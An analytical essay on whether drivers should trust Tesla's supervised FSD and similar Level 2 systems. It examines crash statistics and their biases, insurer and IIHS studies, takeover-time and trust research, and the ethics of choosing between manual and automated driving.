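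Tesla's customers in Australia and New Zealand have had FSD since September 2025. In the first year, cars using it had 40% fewer collisions per kilometre, major and minor together, than manually driven Teslas, according to techAU's *Driving with FSD enabled is definitively safer after 160 million km*. In North America, the reduction is roughly 60%. The Australasian figure is based on only about 90 collisions with FSD on, and the smaller reduction is hard to explain without a breakdown by road.

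### What the road classes leave out

Conditions still vary widely on roads of the same type. In the same filing, Tesla states that it did not control for traffic density, weather and road surface, time of day and light, or the complexity of the situation, such as how often the car had to merge in heavy traffic. It warns readers to treat the differences as associations, not as effects of FSD. The two groups of cars may also differ, because all those on FSD had Hardware 4, a recent version of Tesla's onboard computer, while Tesla defines the hand-driven group only by its active safety features.

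Easier conditions might account for the remaining ratio of 1.9. Suppose that some conditions, such as heavy rain at night, are 5.4 times as dangerous as the rest, and that they make up 30% of hand-driven miles but only 5% of FSD miles. The crash rate would then be 1.9 times as high for hand-driven miles, even if both ways of driving were equally safe. Drivers would have to be very selective about when they use FSD, but many probably are. Reuters reports research showing that people often avoid driver assistance in complicated traffic, where it feels unsafe to them.

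Koopman makes the same objection in *New Tesla FSD safety data* and adds about a dozen others. He was writing about Tesla's November 2025 report, which gave different numbers but used much the same method. Some of his objections, such as those about old cars and tow-away crashes, apply only to the comparison with the American average. The ones that matter here concern problems that could also distort the comparison between FSD and a hand-driven Tesla.

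Driving easier miles clearly improves FSD's crash figures. Koopman mentions reports that it switches off in sun glare, which is hard for people too. The driver then has to drive the dangerous stretch manually, and any crash more than a few seconds after the switch-off counts as a manual-driving crash.

The comparison probably also favours FSD because its drivers differ from others. Those who pay for it may be older, live in richer areas and use better roads, in which case they would crash less often even without it. Tesla could test this by comparing how often owners with and without FSD crash when driving manually. If the owners with FSD crash less often then too, the system accounts for less of the difference in crash rates.

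The effect of missing severe crashes is harder to judge. A violent impact can destroy the equipment that reports it, and Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it never received data. Tesla concedes that damage and poor mobile coverage may prevent it from recording some events, as the Office of Senator Markey (2026) points out in a letter to NHTSA. The missing crashes make Teslas look better compared with other cars. They make FSD look better compared with hand driving only if a larger share of FSD's crashes go missing. That might happen if inattentive drivers tend to hit things without braking, but Tesla has published nothing that would settle the question.

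Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. NHTSA uses 30 seconds for the crash reports it requires from carmakers. Suppose FSD enters a junction badly and the driver takes over, struggles to recover and hits another car eight seconds later. NHTSA would class that crash as involving driver assistance, but Tesla would class it as manual driving. The shorter window therefore favours FSD, as Koopman says, although the 30-second window would also include some crashes that had nothing to do with the system, such as when a driver switches it off to park and then scrapes a pillar.

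However, the five-second window can't explain the whole gap. Tesla counted 1,579 major collisions with FSD over 9.48 billion miles. For FSD's crash rate to match that of hand driving, more than 2,000 others would have to have happened between five and 30 seconds after the system went off, which is more than Tesla attributes to FSD in total.

Koopman also complains that Tesla doesn't clearly define "highway", and he suspects that it leaves out some dangerous rural ones. He compares airbag crashes on highways with deaths on rural roads, which shows that the category is unclear but not in which direction this skews the figures. The later European filing partly addresses his objection, since it divides non-highway roads into three classes and FSD does better on each.

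Koopman concludes that the figures are no use for judging FSD's safety, and that a fair comparison might or might not show it to be more dangerous than driving by hand. This seems slightly too harsh now that figures by type of road are available. The remaining biases would have to be large and mostly run in the same direction to reverse a gap of 1.9. They may well do so, but it is more likely that drivers who use FSD where they now choose to use it have somewhat fewer serious crashes than they would by hand. Nobody outside Tesla can calculate how many fewer.

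The figures are least helpful in poor visibility. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded an investigation of FSD to an engineering analysis (EA26002) covering about 3.2 million vehicles. According to Digital Trends, investigators are examining whether the system recognises when glare, dust or something else in the air has degraded its cameras' view, and whether it then warns the driver. The upgrade followed nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA has said the available data raise concerns about both the original software and a later update.

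Nine crashes among so many cars do not show that FSD drives worse than a person in glare, and nobody has published how many miles it has driven in such conditions. Still, a driver heading into a low winter sun should start by assuming the car's error rate is much higher than the fleet's record suggests, and shouldn't count on a warning.

### What insurers have found

Research on older systems shows that automation can easily get credit for a benefit that comes from other safety equipment. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which is affiliated with IIHS, compared insurance claims for cars with different equipment. Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 with collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles and property. Adding ProPILOT Assist, a Level 2 system that keeps the lane and the distance to the car ahead, brought no further reduction.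 BMW's equivalent, Driving Assistant Plus, also brought no further reduction in cars from 2013 to 2017.

Claims data include many low-speed bumps in places where drivers wouldn't use such a system, so they could hide a benefit on fast roads. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore looked at police-reported crashes on motorways and similar roads in 17 states, and included only the kinds that lane and distance keeping might prevent. The results for Nissan looked good at first. Compared with Rogues that had no crash-avoidance features, those with warning and emergency braking had 49% fewer crashes in which they ran into the vehicle ahead, and those with ProPILOT Assist had 62% fewer.

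Cicchino then repeated the analysis on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would rarely have the system on, and the advantage remained. Something else about the cars or their drivers must have caused at least part of it. Headlights may have been one cause, since according to IIHS (2024), Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have the better headlights, and the difference in crash rates was greatest in the dark. For the BMWs, she found no significant benefit even on motorways.

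IIHS's president, David Harkey, concluded that partial automation is a convenience, like heated seats, and not a safety technology. That fits the systems in the study, but they were simple, required hands on the wheel and are now between seven and 13 years old, so they provide little evidence about software that handles junctions. Cicchino also knew only which cars had the equipment, not whether it was on. Tesla does know when its system is on, but its analysis has no check like hers on slow roads, where an effect that should have disappeared did not.

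Findings on newer systems from other makers are mixed. In a study by Leslie and colleagues that Cicchino cites, GM cars with Super Cruise crashed about as often on motorways as those without it. In another, by LeBlanc and colleagues, Cadillac drivers braked hard less often with Super Cruise on than when driving by hand in similar conditions. Less hard braking is encouraging, but it doesn't show that Super Cruise reduces crashes.

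The evidence is much stronger for features that step in when the driver has made a mistake. HLDI's latest study, described in IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026), covers Mazdas from 2015 to 2023. Cars with emergency braking and collision warning had 13% fewer claims for damage to others. Those with the fullest package, which added emergency braking in reverse and lane-departure prevention, had 39% fewer. Insurers' data therefore show the car doing better than the driver mainly when it steps in after the driver has failed to brake, and offer little support for letting it do the ordinary driving.

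Some insurers are nevertheless starting to charge Tesla owners less if they use FSD, and Zurich Australia already does. Its discount is some evidence that the system is safer, but not the confirmation that techAU takes it to be. An insurer can set its price knowing only that FSD users make fewer claims, and it can profit from the discount even if the reason is that careful people like the software.

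### Cars with nobody at the wheel

Driverless taxis allow a cleaner test because no one on board can take over. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) summarises the most recent comparison, by Teoh and colleagues at IIHS. Waymo's driverless cars were in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. This result is impressive, especially because IIHS had found so little benefit in partial automation.

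It shows that a machine can drive more safely than people do, at least where Waymo operates. But Waymo maps each city in detail before starting service there, and private owners have different software and cars. The nearest equivalent for FSD is Tesla's own taxi service, which uses a modified version of the software. Motorhead puts that fleet's fully driverless mileage at nearly 2 million by the end of September. Hand-driven Teslas have about one major collision in that distance, so it is far too early to compare their safety with that of the driverless taxis.

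Crash types can give some idea of how automated cars and people drive differently. Jang compared 828 crashes of automated cars from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers', at 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. For single-vehicle crashes, the figure was 0.19 to 0.56 times. The ranges come from different ways of deciding which crashes were serious enough to compare. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit someone else, whereas the two were equally common for human drivers.

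These figures are shares, so they don't measure how often such cars crash. An AI model sorted the crashes using the companies' written descriptions, and it agreed with the official coding of crash types only 74% of the time. Jang's checks suggest that the result for single-vehicle crashes holds despite these errors, while the result for turning is less certain.

Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), whose study Jang also discusses, matched 2,100 accidents of automated and driver-assisted cars with 35,113 accidents of ordinary cars in similar conditions. The automated cars did better in most situations, but they were 5.25 times as likely as ordinary cars to have an accident at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as likely when turning. The turning result seems to conflict with Jang's, but Jang looked only at what share of driverless cars' crashes were of each kind, while Abdel-Aty and Ding estimated the odds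 of an accident under given conditions and included cars with a driver.

The figure for dawn and dusk may be more relevant to the owner of a Level 2 car, because the data include cars like theirs and the figure is consistent with NHTSA's concern about visibility. But it covers software from 2024 or earlier, so the exact multiple shouldn't carry much weight.

### How many miles count as proof

Tesla's staff drove about a million miles in Europe using FSD before customers there could use it. Tesla reports that the system's performance caused no collisions. A simple calculation called the rule of three shows why a clean record like this is less informative than it sounds.

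Let p be the chance of a collision in any one mile. The chance of getting through n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5% when pn equals the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. So after n miles without a collision, one can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below:

3/n

After a million miles without a collision, the true rate could still be as high as three collisions per million miles. Teslas driven by hand in Europe have about 1.2 per million miles, counting both major and minor collisions. At that rate, an ordinary owner driving by hand would have about a 30% chance of covering a million miles without a collision. Tesla's test staff also drove nearly two million miles by hand without one.

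Under the same rule, personal experience is even weaker evidence. An owner who has driven 20,000 miles on FSD without a major collision can rule out only rates above about one per 6,700 miles, which is about 300 times the rate for hand-driven Teslas. The rule also assumes that the miles are independent and resemble those to come, so 20,000 miles on the same commute are weaker evidence still of how FSD will perform on a mountain road in November.

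Comparing death rates takes far more driving still. Kalra and Paddock estimated for RAND, an American research institute, in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. This figure again comes from the rule of three, applied to an American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A real fleet will have some deaths, and estimating its death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

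FSD now covers more than that in a year. Tesla's figure of 6.0 million miles is based on 1,579 major collisions, so its random error is only about 5%. More miles of the same kind would reduce this error but not the biases that Koopman describes. Tesla has not published a death rate for these miles, and says its automatic crash reports can't provide one.

Crash counts from other sources don't show who drives better either. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports a record 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. But the number of FSD customers grew by about two thirds in a year, so the count could have risen while the rate fell. Teslas cover about 790 million miles on FSD in an average month. At RAND's death rate for all American vehicles, there would be eight or nine deaths over that distance. Four fatal crashes aren't alarming by that measure,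 but it again compares new cars, mostly on highways, with older cars on all roads. NHTSA can't make a much better comparison, because it doesn't require manufacturers to report how far their cars drive.

An average over twelve months also mixes several versions of the software. On urban collector roads, FSD's rate of major collisions fell by 43% between 2024 and 2025. Former Tesla employees told Reuters that each update improved some parts of the car's behaviour and worsened others. The newest version may therefore drive better than the published average, or worse in some respects.

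### What a Level 2 figure measures

Tesla compares FSD with human drivers, but a human supervised every FSD mile. If the car headed for a barrier and the driver steered it away, no crash was recorded. Tesla also counted a crash against FSD if the driver took the wheel needlessly and hit something within five seconds. The figures therefore measure the car and driver together. They can help a driver decide whether to switch the system on, provided that the driver supervises about as well as the average user.

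Crash figures for the car and driver as a team are a poor measure of how often the car makes mistakes. If the team has one major collision in 6 million miles, not counting crashes that other people cause, the car might make a serious mistake every 600,000 miles, with drivers catching 90% of them, or every 60,000 miles, with drivers catching 99%. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would have to correct a serious mistake once in 50 years in the first case and once in five years in the second. The crash rate is the same, but a driver in the second car has much more reason to act on a suspicion that the car is wrong.

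A supervised car can record no safety-critical events and still need its driver's help. Tesla reports no such events in its tests on fixed routes in six European cities, which covered more than 230,000 encounters with junctions, crossings and similar features. Yet its trained drivers intervened at 846 of 34,024 traffic lights (about one in 40) and 191 of 2,707 stop signs (about one in 14).

Even these counts don't show who was right. Tesla scored an encounter as a failure if the driver judged that they had to intervene for safety or to avoid breaking the law. In some of those cases the car might have stopped by itself a moment later, and in others it would have gone through the red light. Deciding how far to trust the driver or the car when they disagree requires knowing what the car would have done if the driver hadn't intervened, which crash rates don't measure.

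## How well do drivers supervise, and do they know when to step in?

To supervise a Level 2 car well, a driver has to catch its mistakes and leave it alone when it is driving correctly. In the formula for overriding, the hit rate measures the first ability and the false-alarm rate measures the second. Crash averages don't show either rate.

### Why watching is harder than driving

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then mostly watches for rare failures, which people do badly, and has to step in when one occurs, using skills they no longer practise. Better automation makes this worse, because a driver whose car needs help once in five years has less reason to expect trouble, and less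 experience of dealing with it, than one whose car needs help every day.

In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, a task meant to resemble a radar operator's. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Bainbridge concluded from such research that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens.

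According to *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, some drivers lose track of the traffic because they pick up a phone or use the car's screen, while others keep looking ahead as their minds wander, which happens easily on a monotonous drive. Both need time to work out what is going on, and a sudden failure may not leave them any. Automatic steering also breaks the link through which drivers' eyes continuously guide their hands. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* cites an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which drivers who took over from automatic steering to avoid an obstacle drove less steadily and came closer to a collision than those who had been steering all along.

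Some evidence suggests that supervising keeps drivers busy. The AAA Foundation's *A multi method approach to understanding drivers experiences and behavior* describes an experiment in which a reaction test showed a higher workload with Level 2 automation than without it, so the drivers may have been paying more attention to the road. One FSD user told Mukherjee and colleagues that watching both the car and the traffic was like having "almost 2 sets of drivers". However, *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue, 2025) cites a meta-analysis by Vasta and Biondi that found no significant difference in workload.

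This extra effort may not last. Vasta and Biondi suggest that workload might fall only once drivers have experience with automation, or late in a long drive. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* reports a trial in which 29 people drove for four weeks with Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 system. By the second fortnight, they were more likely to do something distracting or take both hands off the wheel when using Pilot Assist than when driving manually. Two of the three groups had become worse since the first fortnight, and the third had done these things a lot from the start.

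Even adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead but doesn't steer, can have this effect. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that as drivers of a Range Rover Evoque grew familiar with the system, they became more likely to look at or pick up a phone while it was on, although they didn't text more. These groups were small and their systems were simpler than FSD, but a more capable system seems unlikely to make drivers more watchful.

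A Tesla driver may not have been supervising at all when his car crashed in Fairfield, California, just before midnight on 13 October 2026. The car drove into closed lanes of Interstate 80, which police had marked with cones, flares and emergency lights, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring both officers inside. The 22-year-old driver told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD switched on.

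The driver's statement is the main evidence so far that FSD was on, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). Investigators have not independently confirmed it, and the highway patrol has not released the car's model or software version. NDTV's *Sleeping Driver Using Tesla's Self-Driving Mode Crashes Into Police Car* (2026) nevertheless reported the use of FSD as fact. If the driver is right, FSD failed to respond to a well-marked closure, and the driver monitoring failed to wake him or stop the car in time. If FSD was off, he fell asleep while driving by hand. The car's logs may show which happened.

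### Watching the hazard and hitting it anyway

A driver can look straight at a hazard and still not act, as Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) found in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. They worked at Volvo Cars and recruited 106 of its employees, none of whom developed automation or drove test cars for a living. Each sat at the wheel of an SUV that followed another car around a test track near Gothenburg at up to 70 km/h. The SUV steered itself and kept its distance almost perfectly.

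After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved around an object in the lane, either a full garbage bag or a balloon shaped like a stationary car. Participants could see the object briefly from a bend more than ten seconds earlier, but the car in front then hid it until about three seconds before they would reach it.

In the first experiment, the SUV braked for the object by itself. The researchers had told the 30 participants to supervise, but gave them few details and no reminders. Eleven of them looked away from the road or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a time, and the longest lapse lasted almost 40 seconds. One person was asleep when the object appeared, and afterwards pressed the accelerator when the researchers asked for the brake.

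In the other two experiments, the SUV did nothing about the object, so the participants had to act.

| Group | Drivers | Preparation | Reminders | Hit the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment | 16 | Written manual on the system's limits | To watch the road | 5 (31%) |
| Third experiment, hands free | 30 | Classroom training with videos | To watch the road | 7 (23%) |
| Third experiment, hands on wheel | 30 | Classroom training with videos | To watch the road and hold the wheel | 9 (30%) |

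The reminders improved attention. Shortly before the object reappeared, these participants were looking at the road 93% of the time, compared with 76% in the first experiment. Yet 21 of the 76 (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Neither the training nor a hand on the wheel made a difference larger than chance could explain.

Most of the drivers who crashed said they had trusted the car or had realised too late that they needed to act. One was about to steer but held back "because I thought the car would steer away from the bag". The drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car's ability to handle the situation at an average of 6.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.8 for the others.

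*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) uses the videos of these 76 drivers to time their responses. The 21 who crashed were all among the 46 drivers with high trust, not the 26 with low trust. Both groups first looked surprised at about the same moment, more than seven seconds before they reached the object. But the drivers with high trust typically began to steer only 1.1 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.9 seconds for those with low trust. At 70 km/h, the difference is about 16 metres. About half of those who crashed never steered, and none braked.

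So the drivers with high trust mostly noticed the hazard in time but seem to have waited for the car to deal with it. A camera aimed at their faces would have counted nearly all of them as attentive. In terms of the override rule, they had seen the evidence, but their initial estimate of how often the car makes mistakes was far too low.

Pipkorn and colleagues warn that the link between trust and crashing is only an association. Participants rated their trust after the event, and those who had just hit a balloon without intervening might have explained their inaction as trust. The track had no other traffic, and the participants knew they were in a study. Some may have thought hitting a garbage bag would be harmless, and two of the five who hit it in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene.

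The 28% figure therefore probably overstates how often an attentive driver would hit a real stationary car. But participants in the third experiment had learned about the system's limits within the previous two weeks and had seen it drive well for only half an hour, while an owner may have read the manual once, a year ago, and seen it drive well for hundreds of hours.

Waiting for the car to act can also be right. *Do you trust me?* describes a study in which a hazard suddenly appeared and the car swerved to avoid it, with a hidden human driver acting as the automation. After only a couple of hours in the car, most participants let the manoeuvre happen. The researchers took this as a sign of trust, but they had no questionnaire to confirm it, and some participants may have been too slow to intervene. The same inaction would have led to a crash on Volvo's track. Drivers who haven't decided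 in advance how late they will let the car brake will probably struggle to tell these situations apart in the last three seconds.

### How long a takeover takes

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the car's request or the hazard's appearance until the driver steers or brakes. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies, nearly all in simulators. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, and the averages for different experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels about 85 metres in 2.72 seconds.

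The longest times, around 20 seconds, come from an experiment in which the car gave participants a 60-second countdown. They used some of that time, so the result doesn't show that anyone needs 20 seconds to react. At the other extreme, people who had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds. Drivers were generally faster when the situation was urgent, when a sound or vibration came with the request, and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower when they had been holding a device or looking at something other than the road.

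*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) notes that a significant share of drivers take much longer than average to take over. The paper calls Zhang and colleagues' 520 pooled figures takeover cases, but each is the average or median for a group, so individual drivers' times vary more than these figures do. A system that allowed only the average 2.72 seconds would give many drivers too little time.

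Takeover times seem somewhat shorter in real cars. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers, averaging 0.83 to 3.10 seconds depending on the manufacturer. Drivers of Cadillacs with Super Cruise took 2.4 seconds hands-free and 1.8 seconds with at least one hand on the wheel. Holding the wheel saves some time when the car signals a takeover, but it didn't help Volvo's participants, who got no such signal.

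A request to take over can itself draw the driver's eyes from the road. Fourteen people each drove a Cadillac with Super Cruise for a month, and the system handed back control 265 times in 5,514 miles, or about once every 21 miles. The typical share of glances at the road fell from 91% before a handover to 69% after, as drivers looked back and forth between the road and the instruments.

Liang and colleagues report that drivers with very little time to take over tend to overreact, while more time leads to steadier driving and fewer accidents, up to a point. If the request comes too early, drivers may mistake it for a false alarm and ignore it.

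Drivers' choices also depend on how much time they have. In the simulator experiments in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, the car suggested what to do, and participants with more than 3.5 seconds to decide came close to the best possible choices. With less time, they tended to choose the cautious option whatever the car suggested, for example by always avoiding a possible collision.

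"Best" here means best by the gains and losses that people had assigned to each outcome in a questionnaire, not the fewest crashes. By the standard of the override threshold, always avoiding a collision could be quite sensible, provided it is done gently.

These hurried drivers erred towards acting, whereas those on Volvo's track erred towards doing nothing. The most likely reason is that the simulator alerted participants to a decision they had to make, while the SUV kept driving normally. Level 2 drivers have to expect both situations. They may do more than necessary after an alert, and without one they may do nothing until it is too late.

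Failures are also far more common in simulators than on the road. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), for example, the automation steered towards a motorcycle without warning on every automated drive, and the researchers had told participants beforehand that it might cause collisions. Such experiments show how people react when they expect trouble. An owner whose car makes a serious mistake once in several years will probably be slower to step in.

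### Were the interventions needed?

In an on-road study by Gershon and colleagues, cited by Halin and colleagues, drivers frequently switched between levels of automation, often because the system didn't behave as they expected or preferred rather than because of an immediate risk. A simple count of interventions therefore doesn't distinguish a driver who prevented a crash from one who just wanted to go faster.

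The best-known counts come from California, which requires companies that test automated cars on its roads to report disengagements, in which the automation hands control to the test driver because of a failure or the driver takes over for safety. Companies interpret the rules differently and test on different roads, so the miles per disengagement that journalists used to rank them by are not directly comparable. A company can also raise its figure by telling its drivers to step in less often, which could make the testing more dangerous.

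Engineers can estimate what the car would have done without the intervention by replaying the recorded scene in a simulator with the software still driving. Google, whose project later became Waymo, did this in its first report to California, which covered 424,331 miles up to November 2015. The report listed 272 cases in which the car detected a fault and the driver took over, on average 0.84 seconds later, and 69 in which drivers decided for themselves to take over for safety. In the simulator, the car touched something in 13 of those 69 cases.

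That is about one in five, but the share among all the drivers' interventions must have been much lower, because Google told its drivers to take over whenever they had any doubt and left out the many interventions it judged irrelevant to safety. The other 56 weren't necessarily mistakes, since a car about to break a traffic rule or pass too close to a cyclist needs correcting even if it wouldn't have hit anything.

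In 2020 Waymo published a fuller account, *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, by Schwall and colleagues, including Trent Victor, who led the Volvo experiments. It covers 6.1 million automated miles around Phoenix, nearly all with a trained operator at the wheel. The cars were in 18 actual collisions or minor contacts. According to the simulations, another 29 would have happened if the operators hadn't taken over, so the operators seem to have prevented about six in ten of the contacts that would otherwise have occurred. None of the 47, real or simulated, was likely to cause severe injuries, and in nearly all of them another road user had broken a rule or made a mistake.

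The operators therefore prevented about one contact every 210,000 miles. In California, Waymo reported roughly one disengagement every 13,000 miles in 2019. If the two places were comparable, only about one reportable disengagement in 16 would have prevented a contact. They aren't fully comparable, because San Francisco and its suburbs differ from the suburbs of Phoenix, but the true share could be several times higher and most disengagements would still not have prevented a contact. Intervening this readily can be the right policy when stepping in does little harm, as with the driver who brakes on an 8% suspicion.

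The simulations depend on assumptions about how other road users would have behaved, such as whether a driver who cut in would have noticed the Waymo car and moved back. Waymo also ran them itself, on its own software. Even with these weaknesses, they come much closer to showing who was right than a count of disengagements can.

These results may not apply to owners. Companies train their test drivers, pay them to watch the road and limit the length of their shifts. Owners may be tired after work or distracted by passengers, so they probably catch fewer of the car's mistakes. They may also intervene less often when the car is right, because nobody has told them to take over at the slightest doubt. Waymo's software and roads were different too, so an FSD owner can't conclude that their car needs them to intervene only once in 210,000 miles.

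No carmaker appears to have published similar simulations of its customers' interventions. If owners could see simulations of their own interventions, they would learn whether they had been right to step in, which they can almost never tell from ordinary driving.

### Good drivers and imperfect machines

Without that feedback, drivers have to rely on their opinions of themselves and the car, and most think highly of their own driving. In 1981 the Swedish psychologist Ola Svenson asked students to compare their driving with that of the others taking part. Among the Americans, 88% put themselves in the safer half, as did 77% of the Swedes. Only half of a group can be in its safer half, although most drivers can have fewer crashes than the mean because a minority have so many.

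This belief raises the standard people set for machines. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan showed in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2021) that people want self-driving cars to be considerably safer than the average human driver before they will ride in one. One reason is that a car that drives slightly better than average seems like a step down to someone who thinks they drive much better than average. A sober, rested driver with a clean record has some grounds for thinking this, because the average includes people who are drunk or falling asleep, but far more people make this argument than it can apply to.

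Another reason is algorithm aversion, people's tendency to reject a machine's judgement after seeing it make a mistake, even when it does better than a person. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed this in 2015. In one experiment, participants had to predict how well business students had done, and chose whether their bonus for accuracy would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had first seen how the model performed were less likely to choose it, even though it had made smaller errors than the human. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made similar mistakes.

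Something similar happens on the road. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* quotes a Tesla driver whose car suddenly braked from 80 mph to about 40 on an interstate, in perfect weather and for no apparent reason. The driver stopped using the system for about a month. This may have been an overreaction, but braking that hard could have caused a rear-end collision, and the driver could not know how often it would happen. Unlike a participant in Dietvorst's experiment, the driver also could not directly compare the system's mistakes with their own, many of which they had probably never noticed.

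Being able to intervene may make people more tolerant. In later experiments, Dietvorst and his colleagues found that participants were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A Level 2 driver can always adjust what the car does, which may be why many people who would refuse to ride in a driverless taxi are happy to use FSD. However, if they intervene mainly to correct the car's driving style, they will gain confidence in it without learning to recognise its dangerous mistakes.

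### How trust grows

People trusted the car far too much in the Volvo experiments but showed algorithm aversion in Dietvorst's, probably because of what they had seen. Dietvorst's participants saw the model's errors one after another, whereas Volvo's saw half an hour of nearly perfect driving. People seem to gain and lose trust in a machine faster than the evidence justifies.

Volvo's participants had driven only about 20 miles. By the rule of three, a faultless drive of that length rules out only error rates above roughly one every seven miles. Yet after that drive, some of them rated their trust in the car at the top of the scale and kept their hands off the wheel. When asked why, several said that the car had kept its lane and distance so well. Staying in lane shows little about whether a car will recognise a garbage bag, so these drivers had generalised from an easy task to a difficult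 one.

Seeing a failure didn't reliably correct this. In the second experiment, the SUV drifted into the neighbouring lane 15 minutes before the garbage bag appeared. Six of the 16 participants did nothing about the drift, and five of the 16 later hit the bag. Either they had regained their trust within a quarter of an hour or they saw no connection between the two problems. Victor and colleagues concluded that the trust people acquire while driving may override what they have learned in training.

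Alexandra Mueller, a researcher at IIHS, describes the same process among owners. The system works well often enough that people start to assume they know how it will behave in the next similar situation. But the software can process two situations differently even when they look similar to the driver. A car that has stopped for a hundred queues may still misread a fire engine parked at an angle, and its driver would have no reason to expect that.

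### Drivers who think the car is better

Some older drivers have reached the opposite conclusion from most of Svenson's students. Texas Public Radio's *Seniors embrace Tesla automated driving technology despite questions about safety* (2026) describes Joan Spalding, an 89-year-old who uses FSD on steep, winding roads near Denver. She had several minor accidents and then, two years ago, a serious crash while turning left. When she first used FSD, she noticed that it drove more safely than she would have. Larry Dimmock, 98, thinks he is still a pretty good driver but not as good as his Tesla, which he says hasn't made an error in two or three months.

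Spalding's judgement has a sounder basis than Dimmock's. She has specific evidence that her driving has become worse, and she compares the car with how she drives now. Dimmock relies on a short run without errors, and he could count only the mistakes he noticed.

However, a driver whose abilities are declining may also be less able to supervise. Mueller worries that older drivers won't be ready or able to take control in an emergency. Bryan Reimer, who studies drivers and automation at MIT, wouldn't recommend the system to his relatives. Research on takeover times gives only limited support for this concern. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age. Liang and colleagues compare two studies, one of which found that older drivers took longer, while the other found no difference. But people who volunteer for simulator experiments are probably healthier than average, and few can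 be close to 90.

FSD could well be safer for Spalding than driving by hand, even if she misses many of its mistakes. As with a tired driver, this depends on whether her driving has declined more than her supervision. Even if FSD is safer, she may not be safe enough to be on the road. She says that without the car she would have to move somewhere she didn't need to drive. Compared with her not driving at all, using FSD exposes other people to a risk that can't be measured by its average crash rate or her own good experience, because neither shows whether she could stop the car in time.

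## Should measured performance settle the choice, or do other reasons count?

The main reason to let measured performance settle the choice is that a driver who insists on steering when the car would have done better puts other people at risk as well as themselves. If drivers who follow the figures hurt fewer people over a year than drivers who follow their instincts, the people who would otherwise be hurt have strong grounds to expect drivers to follow the figures.

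People also tend to make exceptions in their own favour. A driver who is late for work can easily convince themselves that the car is being too cautious today. Most drivers think they are safer than most others, as Svenson's students did, so if a rule made an exception for unusually good drivers, most would think it applied to them.

### Human drivers as drunk robots

The philosophers Sparrow and Howard (2017) argue in *When human beings are like drunk robots* that people may risk their own lives but have a much weaker right to risk the lives of others who haven't agreed to it. The public accepts the danger of ordinary driving because it seems necessary for getting around by car, but rejects drunk driving because the extra danger is avoidable. Once driverless cars pose less risk to third parties than human drivers do, the extra danger of human driving becomes avoidable too, and anyone who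 takes the wheel is, in their words, "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot". Sparrow and Howard conclude that driving by hand should eventually be illegal, perhaps at first only in cars that can drive themselves. They also think it is unethical to sell driverless cars until the cars are safer than human drivers.

In *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, Bhargava and Berkey set out the premise behind this argument: if two ways of achieving something are equally available and about equally effective and costly, one must not choose the way that puts others at significantly greater risk of death or injury. They count inconvenience as a cost, and suggest that even a 5 or 10% increase in risk across a large population would be significant.

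Neither argument shows that the owner of a Level 2 car is wrong to drive by hand, because both are about cars that need no supervision. Sparrow and Howard think supervised cars are dangerous, since ordinary people will soon stop watching a system that is 99.9% reliable. But if a driver and system together clearly hurt fewer third parties than the driver alone, the same premise would apply, with the effort of supervising as one of the drawbacks to weigh. Tesla's figures for major collisions can't establish that fewer third parties are hurt, because they count crashes that set off the airbags, and hitting a pedestrian often doesn't slow a car sharply enough to do that.

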